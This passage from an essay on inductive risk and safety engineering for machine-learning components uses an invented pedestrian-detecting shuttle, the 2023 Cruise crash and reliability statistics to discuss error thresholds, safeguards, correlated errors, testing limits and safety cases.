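A more practical objection is that scientists make choices about errors before they have any probability to report. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* describes a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last evaluation, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. Classifying every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while classifying them all as cancer may cause industry needless expense.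 A regulator who sees only the final estimate can't undo either choice. The shuttle's annotators make a similar choice when they decide whether a woman with one foot off the kerb is in its path.

MacGillivray (2019) defends a position closer to Jeffrey's, that value judgements should be made in a structured analysis of the decision rather than informally within the risk assessment. This seems a sensible aim even if nobody can fully achieve it. For instance, the annotators could mark the woman as borderline, and the engineers could report the miss rate with and without such cases.

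### Who decides when the machine has to act?

Under Jeffrey's division of labour, someone receives the probability and then makes a decision. But the shuttle has to stop or go a million times a year, and nobody can consult the town each time, so somebody has to choose the threshold in advance. Leaving it at 50% is also a choice, because it treats a needless stop and a miss as equally bad.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that people who build classifiers have to make social value judgements when they set the costs of errors for training. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, explains that training can instead be "cost-insensitive", assigning every error the same value. Treating all errors as equally costly would be very controversial for the shuttle.

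Part of Jeffrey's reply still holds, because the developers could supply a detector that outputs a probability and let each customer set the threshold. Customers could then use the same detector with different thresholds in a fenced depot and on a busy street, just as the vet and the doctor could apply different thresholds to the same vaccine. This is better than having the developers guess what every customer would want.

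But the developers still need a rough idea of the error costs, because training can't make the probabilities equally accurate everywhere. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* derives training losses from assumptions about uncertain error costs, and finds that common losses, including squared error, are special cases. Using squared error amounts to assuming that every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The shuttle's threshold is probably below 0.1%. If the true probability of a person is 0.1% and the detector returns 0, its expected squared loss is only 0.000001 higher than if it had returned 0.1%, but the mistake could determine whether the shuttle stops. A developer who knows that customers will use very low thresholds can choose a loss that penalises this mistake more.

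The people who set the threshold may also not be the ones affected by false alarms and misses. Passengers put up with the needless stops, while pedestrians suffer most of the injuries from misses. An operator who hears passengers complain about 14 needless stops a day but sees one miss a year will be tempted to raise the threshold. The town therefore has good reason to require its approval for any change to the threshold.

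## Can safeguards make a system safe when a component errs?

The invented shuttle's detector will miss some people at any threshold the town approves, so the builders also have to limit the damage a miss can do. Möller and Hansson grouped their 24 principles of safety engineering into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed a machine-learning version of each. Each strategy relies on assumptions about what can go wrong and can fail when they are false.

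### Inherently safe design

An inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen doesn't need equipment to prevent hydrogen fires. For learned components, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can interpret and input features that are causally related to the outcome. Both make it easier to remove patterns that hold in the training data but not when the system is used.

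In one of their projects, a model predicted which IBM employees would resign within six months. It relied partly on contract terms that required staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. The model was a set of readable rules, so the analysts noticed this pattern and realised it wouldn't last.

The shuttle's detector might similarly learn to associate people with zebra crossings, and then miss people who cross elsewhere. The developers could hide the markings from the detector, which would probably lower its measured accuracy, but it might respond to dipped kerbs instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a comparable problem with loan applications in India, where a surname often revealed the applicant's religion and caste. Removing the surname wouldn't ensure fair decisions, because other features may reveal the same information.

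The strategy assumes that people will recognise a bad pattern. That is realistic for a short list of rules about employees, but much less so for a detector that works from pixels. Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car that used an interpretable model in this way. They also don't count after-the-fact explanations of complex models, because such an explanation isn't the rule the model uses. The comparison with the airship is also loose, since a readable detector can still miss people.

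Restricting a system's operating conditions comes closer to removing a hazard, because a shuttle that never runs in fog can't hit anyone in fog. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows how engineers could set such limits for a self-parking car. The engineers start with a hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and draw a fault tree, which is a diagram of the events that could combine to cause it. They then attach measurable conditions to those events, such as visibility in metres. As the car drives, its software uses current measurements of these conditions to estimate how far to trust the detector.

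Limits help only if engineers set them sensibly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by training a decision tree on simulated drives. Two of the resulting rules appear to let the car travel at over 56 km/h in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, but not when visibility is better. Anyone who read those rules would probably question them, which is an advantage of readable models. The shuttle also needs a plan for when fog arrives halfway along its route with passengers on board.

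### Safety reserves

Builders keep a reserve when they make a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. Developers can do something similar by choosing a model that performs tolerably in every condition they consider possible, even if another model has a lower average loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest minimising

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

θ (theta) stands for one possible set of conditions, such as fog, and R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h in those conditions. R*(θ) is the expected loss of the best available model, the one developers would have chosen if they had known the conditions in advance. The excess loss, R(h, θ) − R*(θ), is how much worse h does than that model. "Max over θ" means taking the conditions in which the excess loss is largest.

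Suppose the loss is the miss rate and the developers consider only clear weather and fog:

| | Miss rate in clear weather | Miss rate in fog | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector for each condition | 1% | 10% | |
| Detector A | 1% | 40% | 30 points |
| Detector B | 3% | 15% | 5 points |

Detector B does better under the formula. Subtracting R*(θ) limits the comparison to avoidable misses, since even the best detector would miss 10% of people in fog. But a small excess doesn't make a detector safe. Detector B still misses 15% of people in fog, and the town may decide that nothing with that miss rate should be on the road.

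The reserve also leads to more misses overall when fog is rare. If 2% of encounters happen in fog, detector A misses 1.78% of people and detector B misses 3.24%. Adding a fog sensor and switching between the two detectors would reduce the miss rate to 1.28% if the sensor always worked. Without switching, B misses fewer people than A only if more than about 7% of encounters happen in fog.

This strategy fails when the real conditions aren't among those the developers considered. A detector with a small excess in clear weather and in fog may still perform terribly in snow.

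Varshney and Alemzadeh also apply the idea of a reserve to groups of people. Developers could require that the expected harm to a protected group be at most 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else. They would have to compare harm per encounter, not total harm. If the detector missed 1% of other pedestrians, it could miss at most 1.25% of wheelchair users, assuming a miss is equally dangerous for both.

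### Safe fail and the option to abstain

A system fails safely if it remains safe when it can't do its job. For instance, a train with a dead man's handle stops when the driver lets go. The counterpart in machine learning is the reject option, which lets a model withhold a prediction. A person then usually examines the case.

The model needs a way to identify the cases it should decline. Commonly, it declines those near the decision boundary, where its answer changes from one category to another. This works where training examples are plentiful, because examples of both categories overlap near the boundary. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary means little where there are no training examples.

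To see why, imagine a very simple detector that uses only the height of an object, x, in metres. Its developers trained it on adults about 1.7 metres tall and litter bins about 1 metre tall, and it calculates the probability of a person as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 1.3)))

| Object | Height | Output | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing | 1.7 m | 0.98 | Yes |
| Child standing | 1.3 m | 0.5 | No |
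| Litter bin | 1.0 m | 0.05 | Yes |
| Adult lying in the road | 0.3 m | 0.00005 | No |

The detector would abstain for the child, who is exactly on the boundary. But it would report a clear path for the adult lying in the road, and it would put the probability of a person about a thousand times lower than it does for a real litter bin. This happens because the formula continues the trend from adults to bins into a region where the developers had no data. They would need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a human reviewer. In the resignation project, one such case was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion.

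Conformal prediction gives abstention a firmer statistical basis. Instead of a single answer, it produces a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. To build the sets, the shuttle's developers could proceed as follows:

1. They set aside 999 labelled images that they didn't use for training.
2. They score each image as 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to its correct label, so a high score means the detector did badly.
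3. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest, because 99% of 999 + 1 is 990. Suppose this score is 0.95.
4. For a new image, they calculate a score for each possible label and keep every label that scores 0.95 or less.

If the detector returns 0.4 for a new image, "person" scores 0.6 and "clear" scores 0.4, so the set contains both and the shuttle should slow down. If it returns 0.02, "person" scores 0.98 and is left out of the set, so the shuttle keeps going.

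The guarantee requires the 999 old images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the correct label's score for the new image is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The score therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct label. This reasoning holds even for a poor detector, but such a detector will often produce sets that contain both labels and are useless to the shuttle.

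However, the 99% is an average over all cases. People are so rarely in the shuttle's path that a system that always returned the set "clear" would meet that target and miss everyone. The developers can avoid this by using only images of people in the first step, which guarantees that "person" is in the set for at least 99% of such images on average. But if 2% of those images show fog, the system could still meet this guarantee by including "person" in the set for all the fog-free images and only half the foggy ones.

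Exchangeability also fails when conditions change. If the developers took all 999 images in summer, the guarantee doesn't apply in winter. New winter images would restore the guarantee for similar weather, but somebody has to notice that the old images no longer match current conditions.

### The Cruise crash

A person can take a day to review a loan application that a model declined to judge, but the shuttle must respond within a fraction of a second. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that only mechanisms like a dead man's switch, which stop operations in a reasonable way, can work at such speeds. But the reasonable way to stop depends on the situation, which the system may have misjudged.

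On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise later hired for a technical investigation, found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. After hitting the woman, the taxi wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi had already stopped with the woman pinned beneath it when it began pulling over. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres), severely injuring her.

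Moving out of traffic can be a sensible response to a side impact, because a stationary car may cause another crash. This safeguard was dangerous here because it relied on the taxi software's assessment of the collision, which was wrong. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own location wrong.

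Cruise paid for this investigation. Koopman (2024), who used it in his analysis of the crash, notes that the technical report is redacted. But the findings are unflattering to Cruise, so there is little reason to think the company invented them.

Staying put would have been safer for this woman, but stopping isn't always safe. A shuttle that stops on a railway crossing endangers its passengers, and an aircraft has to keep flying after an engine fails. Designers therefore need to choose a fallback for each situation and work out what information the system needs to carry it out. After any collision, for example, the shuttle could remain still until a remote operator who can see underneath it confirms that nobody is there.

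### Procedural safeguards and human supervision

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include software that guides non-specialists through setting up a model, and the release of code and data for outsiders to inspect. Outsiders need the data as well as the code because a learned component's behaviour depends on both.

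These measures work only if people carry them out and share what they know. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. According to Cruise, the department said in part that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the taxi had dragged the woman. People may also disable a safeguard that gets in their way. Operators of early steam engines often tied down the safety valves to get more pressure, so builders fitted a second valve that the operators couldn't reach.

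The most common procedural safeguard for AI is a person who checks its output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two mistakes this person can make: following wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem that the system didn't flag (an error of omission). The shuttle's attendant mainly risks errors of omission, because when the detector misses someone, it gives her no advice to question. Most of the recent experiments are about wrong advice, so they are only indirect evidence about her.

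People may often fail to correct a model when it most needs correcting. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 test items on which a model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on the items it had got wrong, and the smaller gain may have been due to chance. The model's low confidence identified difficult items, as a reject option should, but seeing its answers gave people little help in correcting it.

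The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Training may help people reject wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the United States Military Academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. However, the cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and their resistance to bad advice didn't come with a similar willingness to accept good advice.

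Evidence also suggests that experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance on AI and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. A doctor responsible for a patient may check a diagnosis more carefully than an online worker paid a small sum to review examples.

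*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice when they must decide before seeing it, and that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify. Neither remedy suits an attendant who has to watch an empty road for hours, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash did. The shuttle's operator could at least measure how well the attendant watches by occasionally placing a dummy at a safe distance and switching off the detector's response to it.

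### Redundancy and shared errors

An attendant who notices 90% of all pedestrians may notice far fewer of those the detector misses, because both are more likely to miss someone in dark clothes at night. The same problem arises with two detectors. Hansson says designers should make each safety barrier independent of the ones before it, so that it still works when an earlier one fails.

Suppose the shuttle has two detectors that each miss 1% of people, and it stops if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of encounters.

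Now suppose that 0.2% of encounters defeat both detectors, perhaps because the person is wearing something that neither training set included. Each detector still misses 1% overall, so it must miss about 0.8% of people in the remaining 99.8% of encounters. If those other misses are independent, the share of people whom both detectors miss is

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.00802² ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21%

| | Fully independent misses | 0.2% of encounters defeat both |
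|---|---|---|
| Misses by each detector | 1% | 1% |
| Misses by both | 0.01% | about 0.21% |
| People missed per year | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Serious injuries per year from misses | 0.001 | 0.021 |

The shared weakness makes joint misses 21 times as common. A third detector with the same weakness would barely help, because all three would still miss at least 0.2% of people. Even so, the second detector reduces the injuries caused by misses from 0.1 to about 0.02 a year, which is below the town's ceiling of 0.05. It also nearly doubles the number of needless stops if the false alarms are independent. The operator could avoid that by requiring both detectors to agree before the shuttle stops, but the shuttle would then fail to stop for about 1.8% of people.

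Measurements on real sensors show the same pattern in a milder form. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-based detector and one based on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, on the same 187,544 objects. The last column of the table is the product of the two detectors' individual miss rates.

| | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
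|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at any distance | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| All objects within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |

Within 10 metres, the two detectors missed nearly twice as many of the same objects as they would have if their misses were independent. Adding lidar to the camera would still have removed more than two thirds of the camera's misses. The detectors' miss rates are much higher than a vehicle's overall miss rate would be, because they come from single moments, include partly hidden objects, and count a detection only if it located the object fairly accurately.

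Different sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts sunlight, which can blind a camera and leave radar unaffected, with software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the vehicle combines it. If the shuttle's two detectors run on one computer, a computer crash disables both.

Language models share many errors even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark two good models wrong for giving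 the same correct answer.

Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote didn't show which one.

Voting can still be worthwhile. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write programs to the same specification and ran 48 of them on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Yet the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Many of the shared failures came from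 difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. In the shuttle example, two teams that both interpret "in the path" too narrowly will both overlook the child about to run off the kerb.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how much of the improvement expected under independence a vote really delivers. Applied to the shuttle's two detectors, the same calculation gives

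(1% − 0.21%) / (1% − 0.01%) ≈ 80%

This improvement comes from the same pair of detectors whose joint misses are 21 times as common as they would be if the detectors' errors were independent. A safety engineer should report the remaining misses as well as the improvement.

### When can an error-prone component be part of a safe system?

A component that often errs can be part of a safe system if its errors do little harm or if a safeguard catches them in time. The safeguard must not fail for the same reasons as the component, and it must be able to respond in a way that is safe in the circumstances.

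A system can stay safe despite many isolated errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software keeps tracking objects that its detector has already found, and drops one only after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash. The car can therefore tolerate a detector that occasionally misses the vehicle, but not one that can't recognise that type of vehicle at all.

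Suppose the operator of the invented shuttle limits its speed to 2 metres per second and fits a padded bumper that applies the brakes on contact. With equally hard braking, the shuttle would stop in about 0.6 metres instead of 10. If only 1 in 1,000 misses then caused a serious injury, even a detector that missed 20% of people would lead to only 0.02 serious injuries a year (100 × 0.2 × 0.001). The bumper doesn't depend on light or training images, so it should work for people the camera can't recognise. However, the shuttle would have to stay still after contact, which the Cruise taxi didn't do, and journeys would take about four times as long.

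A safeguard may also cover only some of a component's errors. If a language model drafts prescriptions and separate software blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, the software will stop a tenfold overdose but not a normal dose of the wrong drug. A pharmacist might notice the wrong drug, unless she assumes the software has already checked it. The hospital would need to know how many of the model's dangerous errors get past both the software and the pharmacist, and it can't work that out by multiplying their separate miss rates.

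## Can evidence show that a learned component is safe enough?

The hospital could estimate how often dangerous errors reach a patient by testing the model, the dose-checking software and the pharmacist together on a large number of prescriptions. If the trial finds no such errors, the true rate may still be above zero. The upper limit the trial can put on that rate depends mainly on how many prescriptions it covered.

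### What a clean record supports

Let p be the probability of a failure in one trial. If the trials are independent and p doesn't change, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can reject any value of p that would make their clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the 95% upper limit, which satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

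p ≈ 3 / n

About 300 trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1%. The town's limit of 0.05 serious injuries a year means the hypothetical shuttle's detector can miss at most 0.4% of people, so its engineers would need 3 / 0.004 = 750 encounters without a miss. With 100 people a year getting in the shuttle's way, that would take seven and a half years on the route, but perhaps a few weeks with dummies. If the detector missed once, the upper limit on its miss rate would rise to about 4.7 / n, and the engineers would need nearly 1,200 encounters in total.

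Good detectors often fail this test. One that misses only 0.1% of people has a 53% chance of missing at least one person in 750 encounters. Developers can also get a bad detector through by making repeated attempts. If they train 20 detectors that each miss 0.4% of people and test them all, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a clean record. The 95% is the chance that a detector this bad fails the test, not the probability that a detector that has passed is good enough.

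### Failure rates too low to test

Some requirements are far stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour, or one in a billion hours. By the same bound, testers would need three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years with one copy of the system. Even at the required rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

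Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. They required a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours of operation, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.1 million years |
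| 10 | about 114,000 years |
| 100 | about 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In data Littlewood and Strigini analysed from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in another program's failures down to the required rate and found that testers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would alone take about 340,000 years to appear.

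Testing takes less time for systems that act rarely. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of only 16 months. An emergency shutdown system for a reactor is closer to this case than a detector that processes camera images all day is.

Faster computers have also made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this but noted that doubts about the simulator, and about how correct outputs are identified, then limit confidence instead. The shuttle's engineers could generate a billion street images and still not know whether the detector responds to them as it does to real ones. Littlewood and Strigini also denied that they meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends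 on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

### Predicting the next thousand hours

A regulator may want to know how long a system will keep working, which can't be read directly from an upper limit. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini worked out the answer for an observer who knows only the test record.

Let λ be the number of failures per hour. A system with that rate gets through t₀ hours without a failure with probability e^(−λt₀). If the observer considered every rate equally likely beforehand (a "flat prior"), the weight she gives each rate after t₀ clean hours is proportional to that probability. The chance of lasting t more hours is e^(−λt) for a known rate, and averaging it with those weights gives

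P(t more clean hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, she should expect an even chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000.

The flat prior is pessimistic, since it treats 100 failures an hour as no less likely than one a year. A more optimistic prior changes the answer, but then the test contributes very little. Suppose the observer wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure after testing for only 1,000. With the simplest prior of the type that Littlewood and Strigini use, she must have believed before the test that the system had an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without a failure. Almost all her confidence comes from that prior belief, which she has to justify with evidence other than the test.

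### Adding evidence from the design

Engineers usually know something about a program before testing it, because they have inspected the design and followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their 2011 article that good practice is evidence for a program's "probability of perfection", the chance that it has no dangerous faults, but they don't think it supports any particular low failure rate.

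Conservative Bayesian inference combines such a belief with a test record. The engineers state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Let θ be their prior confidence that the program has no faults, and u the unknown probability that a faulty version would survive t hours. After t clean hours, the probability of a failure in the next t hours is

(1 − θ)(u − u²) / (θ + (1 − θ)u)

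The numerator is the probability that the program is faulty, survives the first period and fails in the second. The denominator is the probability of a clean first period. The engineers then choose the value of u that gives the worst result:

| Prior confidence in no faults | Highest chance of failure in the next t hours |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 52% |

The flat prior gave 50%, so strong evidence from the design can make a large difference. This method gives no useful limit without some prior confidence in perfection.

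Nobody would believe that a camera-based detector never misses anyone, so the shuttle's engineers need a weaker starting point. Suppose they are 90% sure, before the trials, that it misses at most 0.1% of people. They want to be 95% sure that it misses at most 0.4%. In the worst case that fits their belief, a good detector misses exactly 0.1% and a bad one only just over 0.4%, which makes the two hard to tell apart. About 250 clean encounters are then enough, compared with 750 under the simple bound. If they start out only 50% sure, they need about 980. (The two methods also answer different questions, because this one gives a degree of belief about the detector itself.)

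The method assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, as the simple bound does. It also assumes that the engineers can justify the 90%, which is harder. They could base it on earlier products of the same development process. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the chance that the next product succeeds, after n successes in n attempts and with no other knowledge, as (n + 1) / (n + 2). To reach 90%, the engineers need eight earlier detectors that all missed at most 0.1% of people. Showing this would take about 3,000 encounters without a miss for each detector, so unless those records already exist, this approach requires far more testing than it saves.

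Expert analysis, the other obvious source of evidence, has a mixed record. Strigini (2025) writes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses are "so often wrong" when they claim that accidents are improbable enough to justify authorising operation.

### When the conditions or the software change

Every calculation so far depends on future cases resembling past ones, but Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise the mix of situations a self-driving vehicle will meet.

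Suppose the invented shuttle's detector has missed nobody in 300 encounters, 6 of them in fog. The limit on the overall miss rate is 1%, but six encounters without a miss rule out only miss rates in fog above 39%. If a fifth of the next winter's encounters happen in fog, the record is compatible with an overall miss rate of about 8% that winter, even if the detector misses nobody in clear weather.

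Updates create a similar problem, because the record without misses comes from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. Retraining a detector is riskier in this respect than correcting one line of code, since it can change the output for any image. If the operator installs a new version every three months, about 25 people will appear on the route while each version is in use. Three months without a miss would then support only a miss rate below about 11%.

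The engineers can replay old recordings through each new version, which would reveal many new mistakes. The results are weaker evidence if they also trained the new version on those recordings. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles would gather evidence faster, since it would encounter 25,000 people in a quarter, but a bad update would endanger more people. A large trial of a language model has the same drawback.

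### Is the machine safer than the person it replaces?

A learned component can be an improvement even if it fails more often than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where people are known to err so often that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The same could be true of driving. Individual crashes, such as those in Tempe and San Francisco, expose faults in a system but can't show whether it crashes more often than people do.

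For deaths, the comparison takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded for the RAND Corporation that test-driving alone can't provide sufficient evidence, because it would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, their figure for showing a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average at the time, was 275 million miles without a death. The zero-failure bound gives the same result:

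3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years.

That only shows that the cars are no worse than the average human driver. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports a RAND estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and the safer cars about 43.6. The standard deviation of the cars' count is the square root of 43.6, or 6.6. A 95% upper limit is 1.645 standard deviations above the count, or about 54.5, which only just matches the human figure. Even then, the cars would pass only about half the time, because their actual count would have to be no higher than the expected 43.6.

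*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that this estimate, like others from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters little with 44 deaths, but it does matter with two or three. By the same formula, cars that halve the death rate would need to drive about 500 million miles, and would again pass half the time. Over that distance, 2.7 deaths would be expected instead of 5.45. An exact calculation for rare events shows that the cars would pass only with no deaths or one, which would happen about a quarter of the time.

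Testing for more common outcomes, such as injuries, takes fewer miles. American roads had about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be evidence of a lower rate. But fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths, because fatal crashes may have different causes from crashes that only injure people.

The human figure is also an estimate. Suppose the 0.3 serious injuries a year for human drivers on the invented shuttle's route comes from three injuries in ten years. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06 to 0.88 a year. The shuttle's rate of 0.1 could be much lower or somewhat higher than that of the drivers it replaces, and we can't tell which from more data about the shuttle alone.

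How people choose and count the human cases can also distort the comparison. If the shuttle parks in fog and the human drivers didn't, the comparison should leave out the drivers' injuries in fog. If drivers reported only half of their minor collisions while the shuttle logs all of its own, the shuttle will look twice as bad as it should. An operator who writes her own comparison has some freedom in these choices, so outsiders need the underlying records as well as her percentage.

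### Safety cases and defeaters

No single number covers all this, so engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. The argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, for example why staged tests with dummies are a good guide to how the system will behave around pedestrians.

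A defeater is anything that would weaken or invalidate part of this argument. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, phrase defeaters as "unless" clauses. They give the example of a small drone whose battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The shuttle's safety case might include these:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
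|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 0.4% of people | 750 clean staged encounters | Unless dummies are easier to detect than people | Repeat some trials with volunteers behind a barrier |
| The trials resemble the route | A year of weather and pedestrian counts | Unless a new school opens nearby | Repeat the counts every term |
| The tested version is the one in use | Installation records | Unless the supplier updates it remotely | Block updates until the engineers have tested them |

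Writing the doubts down makes them harder to forget, gives a reviewer something specific to check, and shows the operator what to watch for after approval. But a list of defeaters includes only what somebody thought of. Gohar and colleagues note that the search for defeaters relies on analysts' judgement and creativity, and that confirmation bias can affect it. They sorted published defeaters into seven categories that could serve as a checklist, but they had only six safety arguments from ten papers to work from, because companies publish so few.

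Some of their categories apply to learned components. For example, a model that predicts wind may have had no training data from streets with tall buildings, or the wind may change over time without the pilot noticing. They also list as a logical fallacy the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. This seems slightly too harsh, because if the next flight resembles those 100, they support a failure rate below 3%. That is real evidence, but far too weak for most claims of safety.

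Burton and Herd explain why more trials can't remove every doubt about such an argument. They use four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The first is chance variation, and the second is doubt about an estimate, which a confidence interval can express. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth is doubt about whether anyone understands the structure of the problem. The limit of 3 / n deals only with the first two. A million clean trials with dummies would make that limit very small but wouldn't reduce the doubt about dummies.

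For a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd place the definition of "pedestrian" at the fourth level because of the semantic gap between what people intend and what they specify. They suggest remedies such as requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, and restricting where it operates. The operator could then lift the restrictions gradually as experience accumulates.

They conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if the surroundings are complicated but engineers understand the system well, or if the system is opaque but the task is simple and well defined. When the surroundings, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with current methods. A detector seems uncomfortably close to this case on a busy street, but not in a fenced depot. The warning is useful, but they don't say how much uncertainty is too much,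 and they leave applying their conclusions to real cases for future work.

Gradually lifting restrictions also exposes the public to some risk while the evidence is being collected. Littlewood and Strigini would rather openly set a less strict requirement for the early years, as a political decision about acceptable risk, than overstate the technical evidence to meet a stricter one.

### Safety cases for frontier models

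Developers and governments have begun to consider safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Safety cases are hard to make for these models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and often have no settled correct answers to test it against. When a company builds a product on another company's model, that model may also change without notice.

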